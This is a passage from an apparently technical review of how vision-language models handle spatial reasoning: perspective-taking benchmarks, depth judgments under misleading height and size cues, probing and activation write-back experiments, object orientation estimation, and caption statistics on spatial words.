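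In another SCOPE task, the model sees one picture and has to imagine moving around the scene by a given angle. When the question was about the camera's view from the new position, GPT-5-mini scored 48.5%, compared with 88.7% for people. It did worse on quarter turns than on half turns, like the models in the psychology tests, and with quarter turns it most often rotated the scene in the wrong direction. The object-view version also asks the model to imagine sitting on a bench and say where a streetlamp is. The bench doesn't turn when the observer moves, so the model can ignore the movement. No model scored above 27%, while people scored 90%.

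Some questions that Kim and colleagues classify as allocentric are easy for models. In one task, the model sees four views of a scene and has to name the object nearest to something behind a standing person. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 97.7% on this task, but only 25.0% when it had to choose which of four views showed, say, a power pole to the front left of a bicycle from the camera's perspective. Kim and colleagues suggest that models can solve the first task by matching objects across the pictures, without working out the scene's layout.

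### Working out where the speaker was

In everyday speech, people often leave their viewpoint unsaid. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026) tests whether VLMs can work it out. Its benchmark, POVBench, has 47 simulated houses. The model gets a sentence about an object that someone saw earlier and up to 30 pictures taken by a virtual robot. It has to choose a picture and point to where the object should be, although the object usually isn't visible.

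Each sentence comes in three versions:

- Inferred: "While replacing the bulb, I spotted the book to the left of the bed." The model has to work out that the speaker was standing at a lamp.
- Stated: the sentence adds that the bulb was in the floor lamp.
- Given: "The book was to the left of the bed." The model gets a single picture taken from the speaker's position.

The third version turns an object-view question into a camera-view question, because the speaker's left is now the camera's left. Comparing the first two versions shows how much of the difficulty comes from inferring where the speaker was.

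The table gives the average distance between the model's point and the correct one, as a percentage of the width of the square picture. An error of 19% is about 97 pixels in a picture 512 pixels wide.

| Model | Inferred | Stated | Given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoPoint-8B | 29.4% | 28.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5% | 31.1% | 18.9% |
| InternVL3-38B | 37.2% | 36.4% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 46.3% | 46.4% | 36.7% |
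| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 48.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Naming the lamp reduced the error by at most 1.2 percentage points for any model. Shirasaka and colleagues take this to mean that the models also have difficulty working out left and right from the speaker's position. But models that ignored the speaker and pointed somewhere near the bed would produce the same result, because naming the lamp couldn't help them.

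Most models made smaller errors when they had the speaker's own view. This fits the gap between camera-view and object-view questions, but the third version is also easier in other ways. The model sees one picture instead of 30, so it can't choose an unhelpful one, and the bed is near the centre because the camera points at it.

Some of the error has little to do with spatial reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B often gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 511, which put its point outside the picture in 21% of the "inferred" cases. MolmoPoint-8B may have done well because it selects locations directly from visual features, whereas most VLMs write coordinates as text.

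Shirasaka and colleagues also tried the task on frames from videos of two real houses and judged by hand whether each model pointed to the right place. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 29% of the inferred cases, 21% of the stated ones and 41% of the given ones. Gemma-4 did better, with 41%, 38% and 47%, although its errors in the simulated houses were much larger than GPT-5.4's. Each percentage is based on only 34 sentences, so the ranking could easily change with more houses.

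### How much of the gap comes from the questions

OmniSpatial's camera-view and object-view questions differ in more than viewpoint. Both groups include questions about number, size, order and distance as well as direction. The example about the dancers is labelled as camera-view, but it requires counting and identifying each dancer's own left foot. So a difference in average scores doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference frame.

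The choice of questions can change the size of the gap considerably. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also tested some models on the full collection of about 8,400 OmniSpatial questions, which includes a training set that draws on other datasets. GPT-4o's camera-view score fell from 76.0% on the test set to 42.1% on the full collection, and its object-view score fell from 39.5% to 24.3%. Its gap therefore halved, from 36 points to 18, while o3's fell from 29 points to 22.

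Human scores offer a partial check on whether the object-view questions are simply harder. If they were, people should also do much worse on them, but people do only slightly worse. However, OmniSpatial's human scores are majority votes among three people, which hide many individual mistakes. If errors were independent, three people who were each right 85% of the time would have a majority vote that was right 94% of the time. The models' scores don't get this boost, so the gap between the models and a single person would be smaller.

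Models can also answer some questions without seeing the picture. Zhang, Jia and colleagues gave two older language models only the questions and answer options. GPT-4-turbo scored 34.0% on object-view questions, only 5.5 points less than GPT-4o scored with the picture. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 42.2% on camera-view questions, nearly double the score for random answers. Both kinds of question therefore contain clues to the answer, so the range of scores that depends on seeing the picture is narrower than it seems. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 22 points above GPT-4-turbo's no-picture result on object-view questions, and 39 points above GPT-3.5-turbo's on camera-view questions. In SCOPE, where the directions are balanced, GPT-5.2 stayed close to 25% without the picture.

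A reasonable answer can be marked wrong when a question's reference frame is unclear. "Is the bottled water on the left or right side of the man?" could refer to the man's left or the viewer's, and many English speakers would answer from their own viewpoint. Ma and colleagues use almost the same wording, about flowers beside a plate, as an example of a question about the viewer's left. In another version of the question about the man, they add "From the perspective of the man" to make this clear. POVBench has the reverse problem, because "to the left of the bed" always means the speaker's left, although a bed has its own left side.

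Few of these benchmarks report scores by the object's angle to the camera, which would help most in identifying the cause. Zhang, Jia and colleagues did so for one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on real photographs that required a change of viewpoint. Its accuracy fell slightly as objects got farther from the camera, and was higher for objects seen at an oblique angle than for those seen from behind. A model that answered from the camera's view should have found the rear views easiest, so the result suggests that the model also made another kind of error, perhaps confusing the object's back with its front. The result is rough because another model estimated the angles and the questions weren't matched across them.

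## Depth judgments when the picture's cues mislead

When a car is seen from the side, telling its left from its right depends on judging which of two things is nearer the camera. A model that judges depth by a simple rule, such as "higher in the picture means farther away", will therefore sometimes choose the wrong side.

Researchers can test whether a model uses such a rule by creating a cue conflict. They move or resize an object so that one cue indicates the wrong depth order, while keeping the true order fixed. For example, if a ball hangs close to the camera and appears higher in the picture than a car on the floor behind it, a model that relies on height will answer that the ball is farther away.

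Van Dijk and de Croon used this method in 2019 on MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from a single image. When they changed only an object's vertical position, MonoDepth still estimated the distance that matched the new position, although slightly too high. When they changed only the object's apparent size and kept its point of contact with the ground fixed, the estimate didn't change.

### Height in ordinary photographs

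In May 2026, Min and colleagues looked for the same habit in VLMs by comparing their accuracy on depth questions where height gives the right answer with their accuracy on those where it gives the wrong one. Height gives the wrong answer in only about a tenth of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench. In CV-Bench, a benchmark of photographs, it gives the right answer in 60.5% of the depth questions and the wrong one in 10.8%. In the rest, the two objects are at nearly the same height.

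| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, height is right | EmbSpatial-Bench, height is wrong | CV-Bench, height is right | CV-Bench, height is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |

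Every model did worse when height was a misleading cue to depth. EmbSpatial-Bench questions have four options and CV-Bench questions have two, which explains some of the difference in scores between the benchmarks. Only 129 EmbSpatial-Bench questions have misleading heights, so Qwen3-VL-235B's score of 41.7% on them has a margin of error of about 8 points, much less than the 32-point gap.

However, the gap doesn't prove that the models use height. Objects on shelves and walls may also be smaller or harder to recognise than objects on the floor. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) points out that a model with an imprecise but unbiased sense of depth would also show a gap if the questions with misleading cues were harder for other reasons.

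### A tunnel where height tells nothing

Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which the camera points along a square tunnel. Two objects sit at fixed distances from the camera, each at any of 16 positions around the tunnel's floor, walls and ceiling. The farther object appears higher in the picture when both are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling. Moving the objects around the tunnel changes their heights in the picture without changing which is nearer, and over the whole set height doesn't predict depth.

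The set has 3,072 pictures with four questions each, such as "Is the red cube closer to the camera than the blue sphere?" Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Farther object is higher | Farther object is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 71.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.2, default setting | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
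| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored close to chance overall, but its answers weren't random. It was right about two-thirds of the time when height pointed to the correct answer and about one-third of the time when it didn't. This is much stronger evidence of a height rule than the photographs give, because the same objects appear at the same distances in both columns.

The tunnel also shows that the habit is weak in some models. Qwen3-VL-235B's gap was 5 points here but 32 in EmbSpatial-Bench, so much of its gap on photographs may come from other difficulties in those pictures. Or the tunnel's converging walls may make depth so clear that the model hardly needs height. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's accuracy in both columns and halved its gap.

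### What more spatial training changed

If models pick up the height rule because they have seen too few spatial questions, training on more of them should remove it. Min and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on 80,000 to 2 million examples from five spatial datasets, and the results differed between models.

NVILA-Lite-2B improved most. With 2 million examples, its accuracy on the misleading CV-Bench questions rose from 40.0% to 93.8%, and its gap there shrank from 34 points to 3. On EmbSpatial-Bench, its gap shrank only from 22 points to 20. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the misleading EmbSpatial-Bench questions fell from 32.6% to 24.0%, while its accuracy on the others rose. Min and colleagues conclude that the bias intensifies with more data even as overall accuracy improves. This holds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on EmbSpatial-Bench and for some of the intermediate amounts of training,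 but not for NVILA-Lite-2B after the full 2 million examples.

RoboRefer-2B starts from the same base model as NVILA-Lite-2B but was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth maps. It scored 59.7% on the misleading EmbSpatial-Bench questions, far better than NVILA-Lite-2B, but still had a gap of 27 points.

Training can also strengthen a different rule, that the smaller object is farther away. In another version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues kept the distances fixed and gradually made the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller. Extra training on 2 million examples raised NVILA-Lite-2B's average score from 53% to 90% when the farther object was the smaller one, and from 49% to 69% when it was the larger one. The model had learned to judge depth in these scenes, partly from apparent size. A model that guesses scores about the same in both cases, so the gap between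 them can grow even as the model gets better at judging depth.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*. SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training, was 8 points more accurate than the original on CV-Bench's questions about relations in the picture. On depth questions with misleading heights, it scored 45.3% and the original scored 54.7%. But the drop amounts to only six of 64 answers and could easily be chance.

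Min and colleagues also looked for the height rule in the models' internal activations. They asked each question twice with the two objects swapped, so that "far" became "close", and subtracted the activations to see how they changed when the relation reversed. The changes for "far" pointed partly in the same direction as those for "above", while the changes for left and right were nearly independent of both. But this overlap is a poor predictor of behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no overlap, NVILA-Lite-2B scored 0.54 before the extra training and 0.55 after it, even though its gap on CV-Bench had almost disappeared.

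A second measure, how consistently a model's "far" arrows point in the same direction from one picture to the next, fitted the behaviour better. Models with more consistent arrows in the tunnel scenes tended to do better on photographs with misleading heights, with correlations of 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench.

### The right order inside, the wrong answer outside

When a model gives the wrong depth order, it may have failed to work out the right one, or it may have worked it out but not used it. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in eleven models.

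Their rendered scenes show two simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor. The model has to choose the nearer shape, so guessing would score 50%. The shapes can float, so their depth, height in the picture and apparent size can vary independently. In one set of 500 scenes, the nearer shape is higher in the picture and both look the same size. In another, the nearer shape looks smaller and both are at the same height. In a third, the nearer shape is lower and looks larger, as it usually does in photographs. Fog, lighting, the floor and the walls provide correct clues to depth in every scene.

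Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% when height in the picture and size were both correct cues, 50.2% when size was misleading, and 42.8% when height was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 7.4% when height was misleading, which means it nearly always chose the lower shape. Height had a stronger effect than size in eight of the eleven models. This matches real photographs, where height is the more reliable cue. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size.

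Zou and Marttinen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict which of two objects was nearer. They averaged the activations of the visual tokens covering each object and gave the probe the difference between the two averages. They trained it on scenes where neither height nor size predicted depth, so it couldn't succeed by learning either rule. In the scenes with misleading heights, the probe identified the nearer object from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations 99.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 42.8% of the time.

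The probe's success shows that the activations contain information that predicts depth order, but not that the model represents the room's layout in a way it can use. A floating shape doesn't touch the floor, so much of the remaining evidence of its depth comes from fog and lighting. Nearby shapes may look clearer than distant ones, and a probe can learn to use that difference. People might also find such scenes difficult.

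The gap between the probe and the model's answers was smaller on photographs, about 8 points instead of 56. On SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depths, the probe was right in 82.6% of the pairs with misleading heights and Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were right in 75.0%. The model therefore still left some depth information unused. When Zou and Marttinen replaced the photographs with plain grey images, the probe's accuracy fell to 40.3%, so it had been using information from the photographs.

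### Writing the depth signal back

Zou and Marttinen tested whether this information can affect the answer by strengthening it while the model was running. The trained probe defines a direction in activation space that corresponds to "nearer". At one layer, they measured which of the two objects lay further along that direction, then pushed that object's visual tokens further along it and the other object's tokens the opposite way. The remaining layers processed the altered tokens as usual. This step, which they call write-back, uses only the probe's reading of the model's own activations, not the correct answer.

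In Qwen3-VL-8B, write-back raised accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% in scenes with misleading heights and from 50.2% to 90.8% in scenes with misleading sizes. The next table shows how much the effect varied between models in the scenes with misleading heights.

| Model | Rendered scenes, before | Rendered scenes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
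| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% | 84.4% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% | 32.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8% | 57.0% | 52.8% | 47.2% |

The controls suggest that the direction of the push matters. Pushing the tokens in random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the push changed the answers the other way. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B not to rely on size and height lowered its accuracy to 36.0% when height was misleading, and giving it a separate depth map raised accuracy only to 51.8%.

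However, write-back doesn't show that models normally encode the correct depth order but fail to use it. The probe is an added component trained on correct depth orders, and write-back inserts its prediction into the model. Although these predictions were almost always correct, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave wrong answers in 29% of the scenes with misleading heights. A probe could also read the depth order accurately from Gemma-4-12B's activations on the rendered scenes, but shifting the activations along the probe's direction barely changed the model's answers. On photographs where both cues were right, write-back lowered Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 85.2% to 78.4%, mostly in cases where the probe had read the order correctly.

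The method also transferred poorly to CV-Bench's depth questions, where it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes a stranger failure, in which models use depth information with the wrong sign (see the section on the models' internals).

### One cue at a time

A model can follow a misleading cue only if it can use that cue. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (July 2026), Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested this ability separately for nine cues, including height, relative size, occlusion, shadows and haze.

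Each scene contains five objects of the same kind. One of them, the target, is either nearer and smaller than the other four or farther and larger, so that all five look equally far away from a certain camera position. Liu and colleagues then add one or two cues. Raising the camera, for instance, makes the difference in depth visible as a difference in height. The model has to classify the target as closer or farther than the rest.

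The twelve models scored between 47% and 56%, and none was significantly better than guessing. They averaged 54% both when height was the only cue and when relative size was. Depth Anything V2, a network built to estimate depth, scored about 99% and 91% respectively on the same pictures, so the cues were clear enough to use. In photographs with many natural cues, the VLMs averaged 61% and Depth Anything V2 scored 94%.

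VLMs barely used height here, which seems odd given how strongly they rely on it in other tests. The choice of models partly explains the difference, since Liu and colleagues tested mostly small or older ones, such as LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, along with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The task is also harder, because the model has to compare one object with four identical ones. Many of the models tended to give one answer regardless of the picture.

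Liu and colleagues measured this preference by subtracting a model's accuracy on near targets from its accuracy on far ones. A model that always answered "near" would score −1, and one that always answered "far" would score 1. The models scored between −0.7 and 0.2, and most preferred "near". For comparison, Liu and colleagues calculated a human score of −0.43 from an earlier study in which people tended to judge the centre of a picture as nearer. That study used different pictures and a different task, so it doesn't show that people would have the same preference here.

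In all twelve models, rewording the question affected the answers more than changing the cues did. The largest differences came from the choice between "closer" and "farther", "in front" and "behind", or "before" and "after". A low score on depth questions can therefore reflect trouble with the words as well as with depth. Object-view questions usually include "in front of" and "behind", so they may have the same problem.

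### Newer models and harder relations

Dan's *CueClash* (November 2026) tests three recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on relations that need more than depth order. In one scene, the models had to judge whether a pink cube could pass between a cylinder and a sphere. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap only 60, because the cube is closer to the camera. Measured on the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so the cube fits. All three models answered that it didn't.

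CueClash has five relations. For each one, a comparison in the flat picture gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements. With little reasoning, the models were 18 to 37 points more accurate on those statements than on the ones where the comparison was misleading. Two of the relations combine misleading cues with other difficulties, such as hidden points of contact. Without those two relations, the gaps were 7 to 29 points.

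When Dan gave the models the objects' coordinates on the ground and the definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly, so their difficulty was mainly in working out the layout from the picture.

Dan also had the models draw each scene from above. The maps mostly kept the correct depth order but made the scene too shallow. On a scale where 0 means the map copies positions in the picture and 1 means it matches the true layout, GPT-5.5's maps scored −0.01 and 0.12 on two sets of scenes, while Claude Opus 5.5's scored 0.60 and 0.63. People looking at real scenes also correct for depth only partly, about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

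CueClash's "closer" questions can't be used to test the height rule, because the lower object is always nearer in those scenes. To test it, Dan went back to CV-Bench, where the three models were 10 to 22 points less accurate on photographs where the lower object was farther away.

### Using a cue and over-using it

Following a cue that is usually right is not a mistake in itself. If the farther object appears higher in 85% of pictures and a model can't use any other depth cue, its most accurate strategy is to pick the higher object as the farther one.

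Cui and colleagues checked whether models rely too heavily on an object's height in the image when judging depth. In CV-Bench's depth questions, excluding those where the objects are at nearly the same height, the farther object is the higher one in 84.9% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose the higher object as farther in 84.9% of cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so in 81.6%. They therefore describe the models as using the cue without over-using it.

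Such a model still makes more mistakes when the cue is wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 20 of the 64 misleading questions wrong. Since it chose the higher object exactly as often as that was the correct answer, it must also have made about 20 mistakes on the roughly 360 other questions. Its error rate was 31% on the misleading questions and 6% on the rest. A gap in accuracy therefore shows that a model uses a cue or something related to it, but not that it gives the cue too much weight. Choosing the higher object the right number of times doesn't prove that the weight is ideal either, since a model with a better sense of depth would rely on height less.

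Cui and colleagues also tested how height reaches the answer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They left the picture unchanged but reversed the vertical part of the vision encoder's position code, so that patches at the top carried the code for the bottom. This changed 51% of the answers that had followed the height rule and 17% of those that had gone against it. Reversing the horizontal part changed 16% and 28%. Shuffling the rows at random had a weaker effect of the same kind, so the experiment shows that the height rule depends on an intact position code, but not that reversing the code reverses the rule. On EmbSpatial-Bench, the reversal changed answers of both kinds about equally often. (The paper's main experiments, on left and right, belong with the other studies of the models' internals.)

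### What this means for an object's left and right

All these tests cover distance from the camera or the layout of a scene, and none covers what is on an object's own left. Depth matters for that question when a car is side-on, because one of its sides is then closer to the camera than the other. If Qwen3-VL-8B could read the car's facing direction and switch to the car's point of view without error, but judged depth as it did in the rendered scenes with misleading heights, it would choose the correct side 42.8% of the time. If the car faced the camera, the same depth errors would usually make no difference.

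An object's height in the image misleads about depth too rarely in ordinary photographs to explain most of the gap between camera-view and object-view questions. If Qwen3-VL-235B did as well on the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where height misleads as on those where it gives the right order, its overall depth score would rise by only about 3 points, while the gaps on OmniSpatial were 25 to 40 points. Height can't explain much of the failure in COMFORT either, because it mostly gives the right depth order when objects stand on a floor seen from above.

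Making a scene too shallow could cause errors more often. In the earlier example, a car faces halfway between the camera's right and the camera itself, and a ball is 1 m further to the camera's right than the car and 1.5 m nearer to the camera. The ball is on the car's right. A model that read the car's direction correctly but halved the difference in depth would place the ball on the car's left, even though it had the depth order correct. The maps drawn by two small Qwen3-VL models in Dan's study were even shallower, keeping only 25% and 31% of the true depth relative to width. If a model flattened the car's direction along with everything else, it would still tell left from right correctly, but it might confuse front and behind.

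*The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few direct comparisons of judging depth and judging what is visible from another viewpoint. The study asked two questions about the same pictures of a green camera and a red ball in realistic 3D scenes: which object is closer, and whether the camera can see the ball. People were right 74.7% of the time on depth order and 86.8% on what the camera could see. The 327 neural networks showed the opposite pattern. Fifteen were within the human range on depth order and three did better than people, but the best score on what the camera could see was 53.8%, barely above chance. The three VLMs, early versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, scored 50% to 52% on that question.

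Judging depth order well is therefore not enough for perspective taking. With further training on the second question, many of the networks came close to human accuracy. They fell back to chance when Linsley and colleagues moved the two objects so that their sizes and positions in the picture no longer revealed the answer, while people still scored 87%. This evidence applies only loosely to today's VLMs, since nearly all the networks were image models tested with simple probes. The second question also concerns level-1 perspective taking, which depends on line of sight and not on left and right.

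The scenes by Jang and colleagues with balls of misleading sizes are more relevant to the question about a car's left. GPT-5 judged depth order almost perfectly in these scenes but still failed on an object's left and right. Wang and colleagues regard reliable 3D perception from the camera's viewpoint as a prerequisite for object-view reasoning. This result is compatible with their view, because GPT-5 may have met the prerequisite and failed at a later step. *OrientSAM* (2026) also concludes that better perception and general geometric cues aren't enough without information about which way the reference object faces.

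A more exact test would use a side-on car and raise or lower the ball in the picture without changing its depth. If the height rule causes models to confuse the car's left and right, they should make those errors when the ball's height is misleading and mostly stop making them when the car faces the camera.

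## Reading which way an object faces, and what training text says about it

A VLM can find a chair in a photograph and judge its distance correctly without knowing which way a person sitting in it would face. It must also know that direction to work out what is on the chair's own left.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, provide evidence that locating an object and estimating which way it faces are separate skills. They trained a VLM to report an object's position, as a box in 3D space, and its orientation. When they removed the depth input, the model could rarely locate objects but could still often estimate their orientation. The share of boxes that overlapped sufficiently with the true ones fell from 69% to 1%, while the share of orientations within 30 degrees of the truth fell only from 61% to 52%.

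### Yaw, fronts and reversals

Most objects stand upright, so the main unknown is yaw, the angle of an object's rotation about a vertical axis. A car facing the camera and one facing directly away differ by 180 degrees of yaw. In indoor scenes shown from several viewpoints, Liang and colleagues' model estimated the objects' upward direction with an average error of 0.1 degrees, but their front direction with an average error of 37 degrees.

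The most damaging error is mistaking an object's rear for its front, which swaps its left and right. Large errors seem to be common. On ARKitScenes, a set of indoor scans absent from its training data, the model was within 15 degrees of the truth for 50.5% of objects, off by 15 to 30 degrees for about 1%, and off by more than 30 degrees for 48%. It was usually either nearly right or badly wrong, as it would be if it mistook one side of an object for another.

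Some objects have no usable front. *Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies objects by how many directions could equally well count as the front: none, one, two or four. A ball has none, an ordinary chair has one, and a plain square table has four.

Even when an object has a front, researchers have to decide what it is. In the instructions for *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang and colleagues define a person's front by the face, even if the body points another way, a vehicle's by its normal driving direction, and a chair's by the direction a sitter would face. DORI, an orientation benchmark, instead gives the example of a person whose body points toward the camera. The two definitions give different fronts for someone looking over their shoulder.

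### Tests that ask only about orientation

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) introduces DORI, a benchmark that tests orientation separately from other spatial skills. It has 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images, 37% of them real photographs. A box marks the object each question asks about, and the prompt explains the terms and gives examples. Each of the seven tasks has a coarse and a fine version. For example, the coarse question about facing direction offers "toward the camera", "away", "leftward", "rightward" and "can't be determined", while the fine version asks for a more precise direction.

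The best scores among 26 models were 64.2% on the coarse questions and 42.9% on the fine ones, where guessing would score 16.5%. Scores differed greatly between tasks. Tasnim and colleagues tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a smaller sample. On the fine question about facing direction, they scored 33.5% to 65.0%, against 19.8% for guessing. When asked how far one object would have to turn to face another, none scored above 17%, against 10.1% for guessing.

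To answer the turning question, a model must combine the direction one object faces with the position of the other, so the low scores could reflect a failure to combine them. But the pictures also differ, with everyday photographs and street scenes in the facing task and furniture and household objects in the turning task. Models judged the orientation of people and animals much better than that of furniture and containers, so the choice of objects probably explains some of the difference in scores between the tasks.

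Fourteen experts also answered 50 questions of each type and scored up to 98%, about 17 points above the best commercial model in that comparison. The experts chose from only three options, one of which was always "cannot be determined", so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 64.2% on the main test. Three annotators agreed completely in 96.7% of the cases they checked from the photographs that Tasnim and colleagues labelled by hand, so most of those photographs do show a clear direction.

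### How much direction a picture contains

Orient Anything V2 is a specialist program that infers which way an object faces. It takes a cropped picture of the object and estimates the probability of each possible angle. It was trained mainly on views of 600,000 computer-generated 3D objects. One of its tests, Ori_COCO, uses photographs of objects, each labelled with one of eight horizontal directions.

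| Program | Accuracy on Ori_COCO |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% |
| SpatialReasoner, a VLM built for 3D reasoning | 14.9% |
| Liang and colleagues' VLM | 64.8% |
| Orient Anything V1 | 72.4% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 86.4% |

The photographs clearly contain far more information about direction than SpatialReasoner's output. The comparison slightly favours the specialist programs, because they receive an image cropped to the object, while the VLMs have to find it. VLMs may also make mistakes when they write a direction as numbers. Liang and colleagues note that a wrong plus or minus sign can cause a severe error. Reversing every sign in the front direction, for example, turns the front into the rear. Giving their model special tokens for the signs raised its score on this test from 60.1% to 62.2%, so sign mistakes seem to explain only a few of the errors.

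On other collections, Orient Anything V2's estimates were within 30 degrees of the listed direction for 73% of objects in Pascal3D+ but only 43% in ARKitScenes. Some of the estimates counted as errors may be reasonable, since the collections often list a single correct direction even for symmetric objects. The program also does worse when something hides most of the object or the view shows few useful details.

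VLMs do better at recognising symmetry. On a task of identifying how many fronts an object has, GPT-4o scored 62.5% and Orient Anything V2 scored 65.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guessing would score 25%.

The specialist program's success depends heavily on how its network was pretrained. With the same orientation training, a network that started from scratch scored 25.6% on Ori_COCO, while one that started from DINOv2, a general vision encoder, scored 79.0%. The best version started from VGGT, a network trained on 3D geometry.

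### What the vision encoder keeps

Many VLMs use vision encoders trained like CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Tasnim and colleagues blame this training for poor orientation scores, because it rewards recognising what is in a picture more than representing its geometry. If they are right, the language model may never receive the information it needs about which way an object faces.

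*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tested this idea by rotating pictures, or objects within them, in steps of one degree. Probes were trained to predict the angle from the vision encoders of four VLMs. The probes' average error was below 3 degrees for every set of pictures. The VLMs' own answers were much worse. For 180 rotations of a picture of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90 degrees" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 142 times.

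Each probe was tested on new angles of the same picture it had learned from, so it could succeed by interpolating between very similar images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) provides a harder test, in which probes had to choose among nine angles for handwritten characters from scripts they hadn't seen in training. They were right 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 11% for guessing.

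A third study, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), found a similar gap between the information in the encoder and the model's answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to identify which numbered dot a line pointed to. A probe could read the line's angle from the vision encoder to within about 2 degrees. The model's answers were off by 4 to 6 dots on average, while an estimate read from the encoder was off by 0.7.

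These experiments all concern rotation within the flat picture. Yaw is different because turning a car changes which of its parts are visible. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing yaw, in six small VLMs. It used a driving simulator to make matching street scenes in which a pedestrian or bicycle, 5 to 50 m away, moved left or right. One set of probes received the average activation over the whole picture. Another received a separate average for each of the left and right halves, so it could use clues such as which half contained the bicycle's front wheel.

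At close range, the second set of probes could read the bicycle's direction well from some vision encoders, especially those of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They could read the pedestrian's direction only partly, and mainly at 5 m. In Ovis2.5, the encoder contained the bicycle's direction at 5 and 10 m, but the language model didn't turn it into a clear signal that could determine the answer. The probes did much better with position. They identified almost perfectly which side of the road a nearby pedestrian was on, and the language model made that information more explicit.

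At 20 m or more, the bicycle probes scored close to chance. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute this to weak vision encoders, but their averaging may also have hidden the signal. A pedestrian 30 m away, for example, covers 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 picture, or about 0.4% of half the picture. The evidence that the language model fails is therefore stronger at close range, and it comes only from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

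### How often captions mention left and right

The COMFORT paper suggests that VLMs may learn to default to the camera's view because people usually caption photographs from the viewer's perspective. This explanation holds only if captions rarely describe an object's own left or right, but most available counts measure how often captions mention spatial relations at all.

The earlier counts found few such mentions. According to *What's left can't be right* (2023), about one in 500 of COCO's human-written captions contains "left" or "right". *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found words for horizontal position in 2.9% of COCO captions, a higher share presumably because it counted more words. Words for depth appeared in 6.5% and words for vertical position in 11.2%. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, *What's "up"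 with vision-language models?* (2023) found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2%.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched four bodies of training text for spatial phrases, then checked 100 matches from each by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way" and relations that weren't visible in the picture.

| Training text | Contains a spatial phrase | Estimated to describe a visible relation |
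|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Molmo training data | 3.3% | 2.2% |

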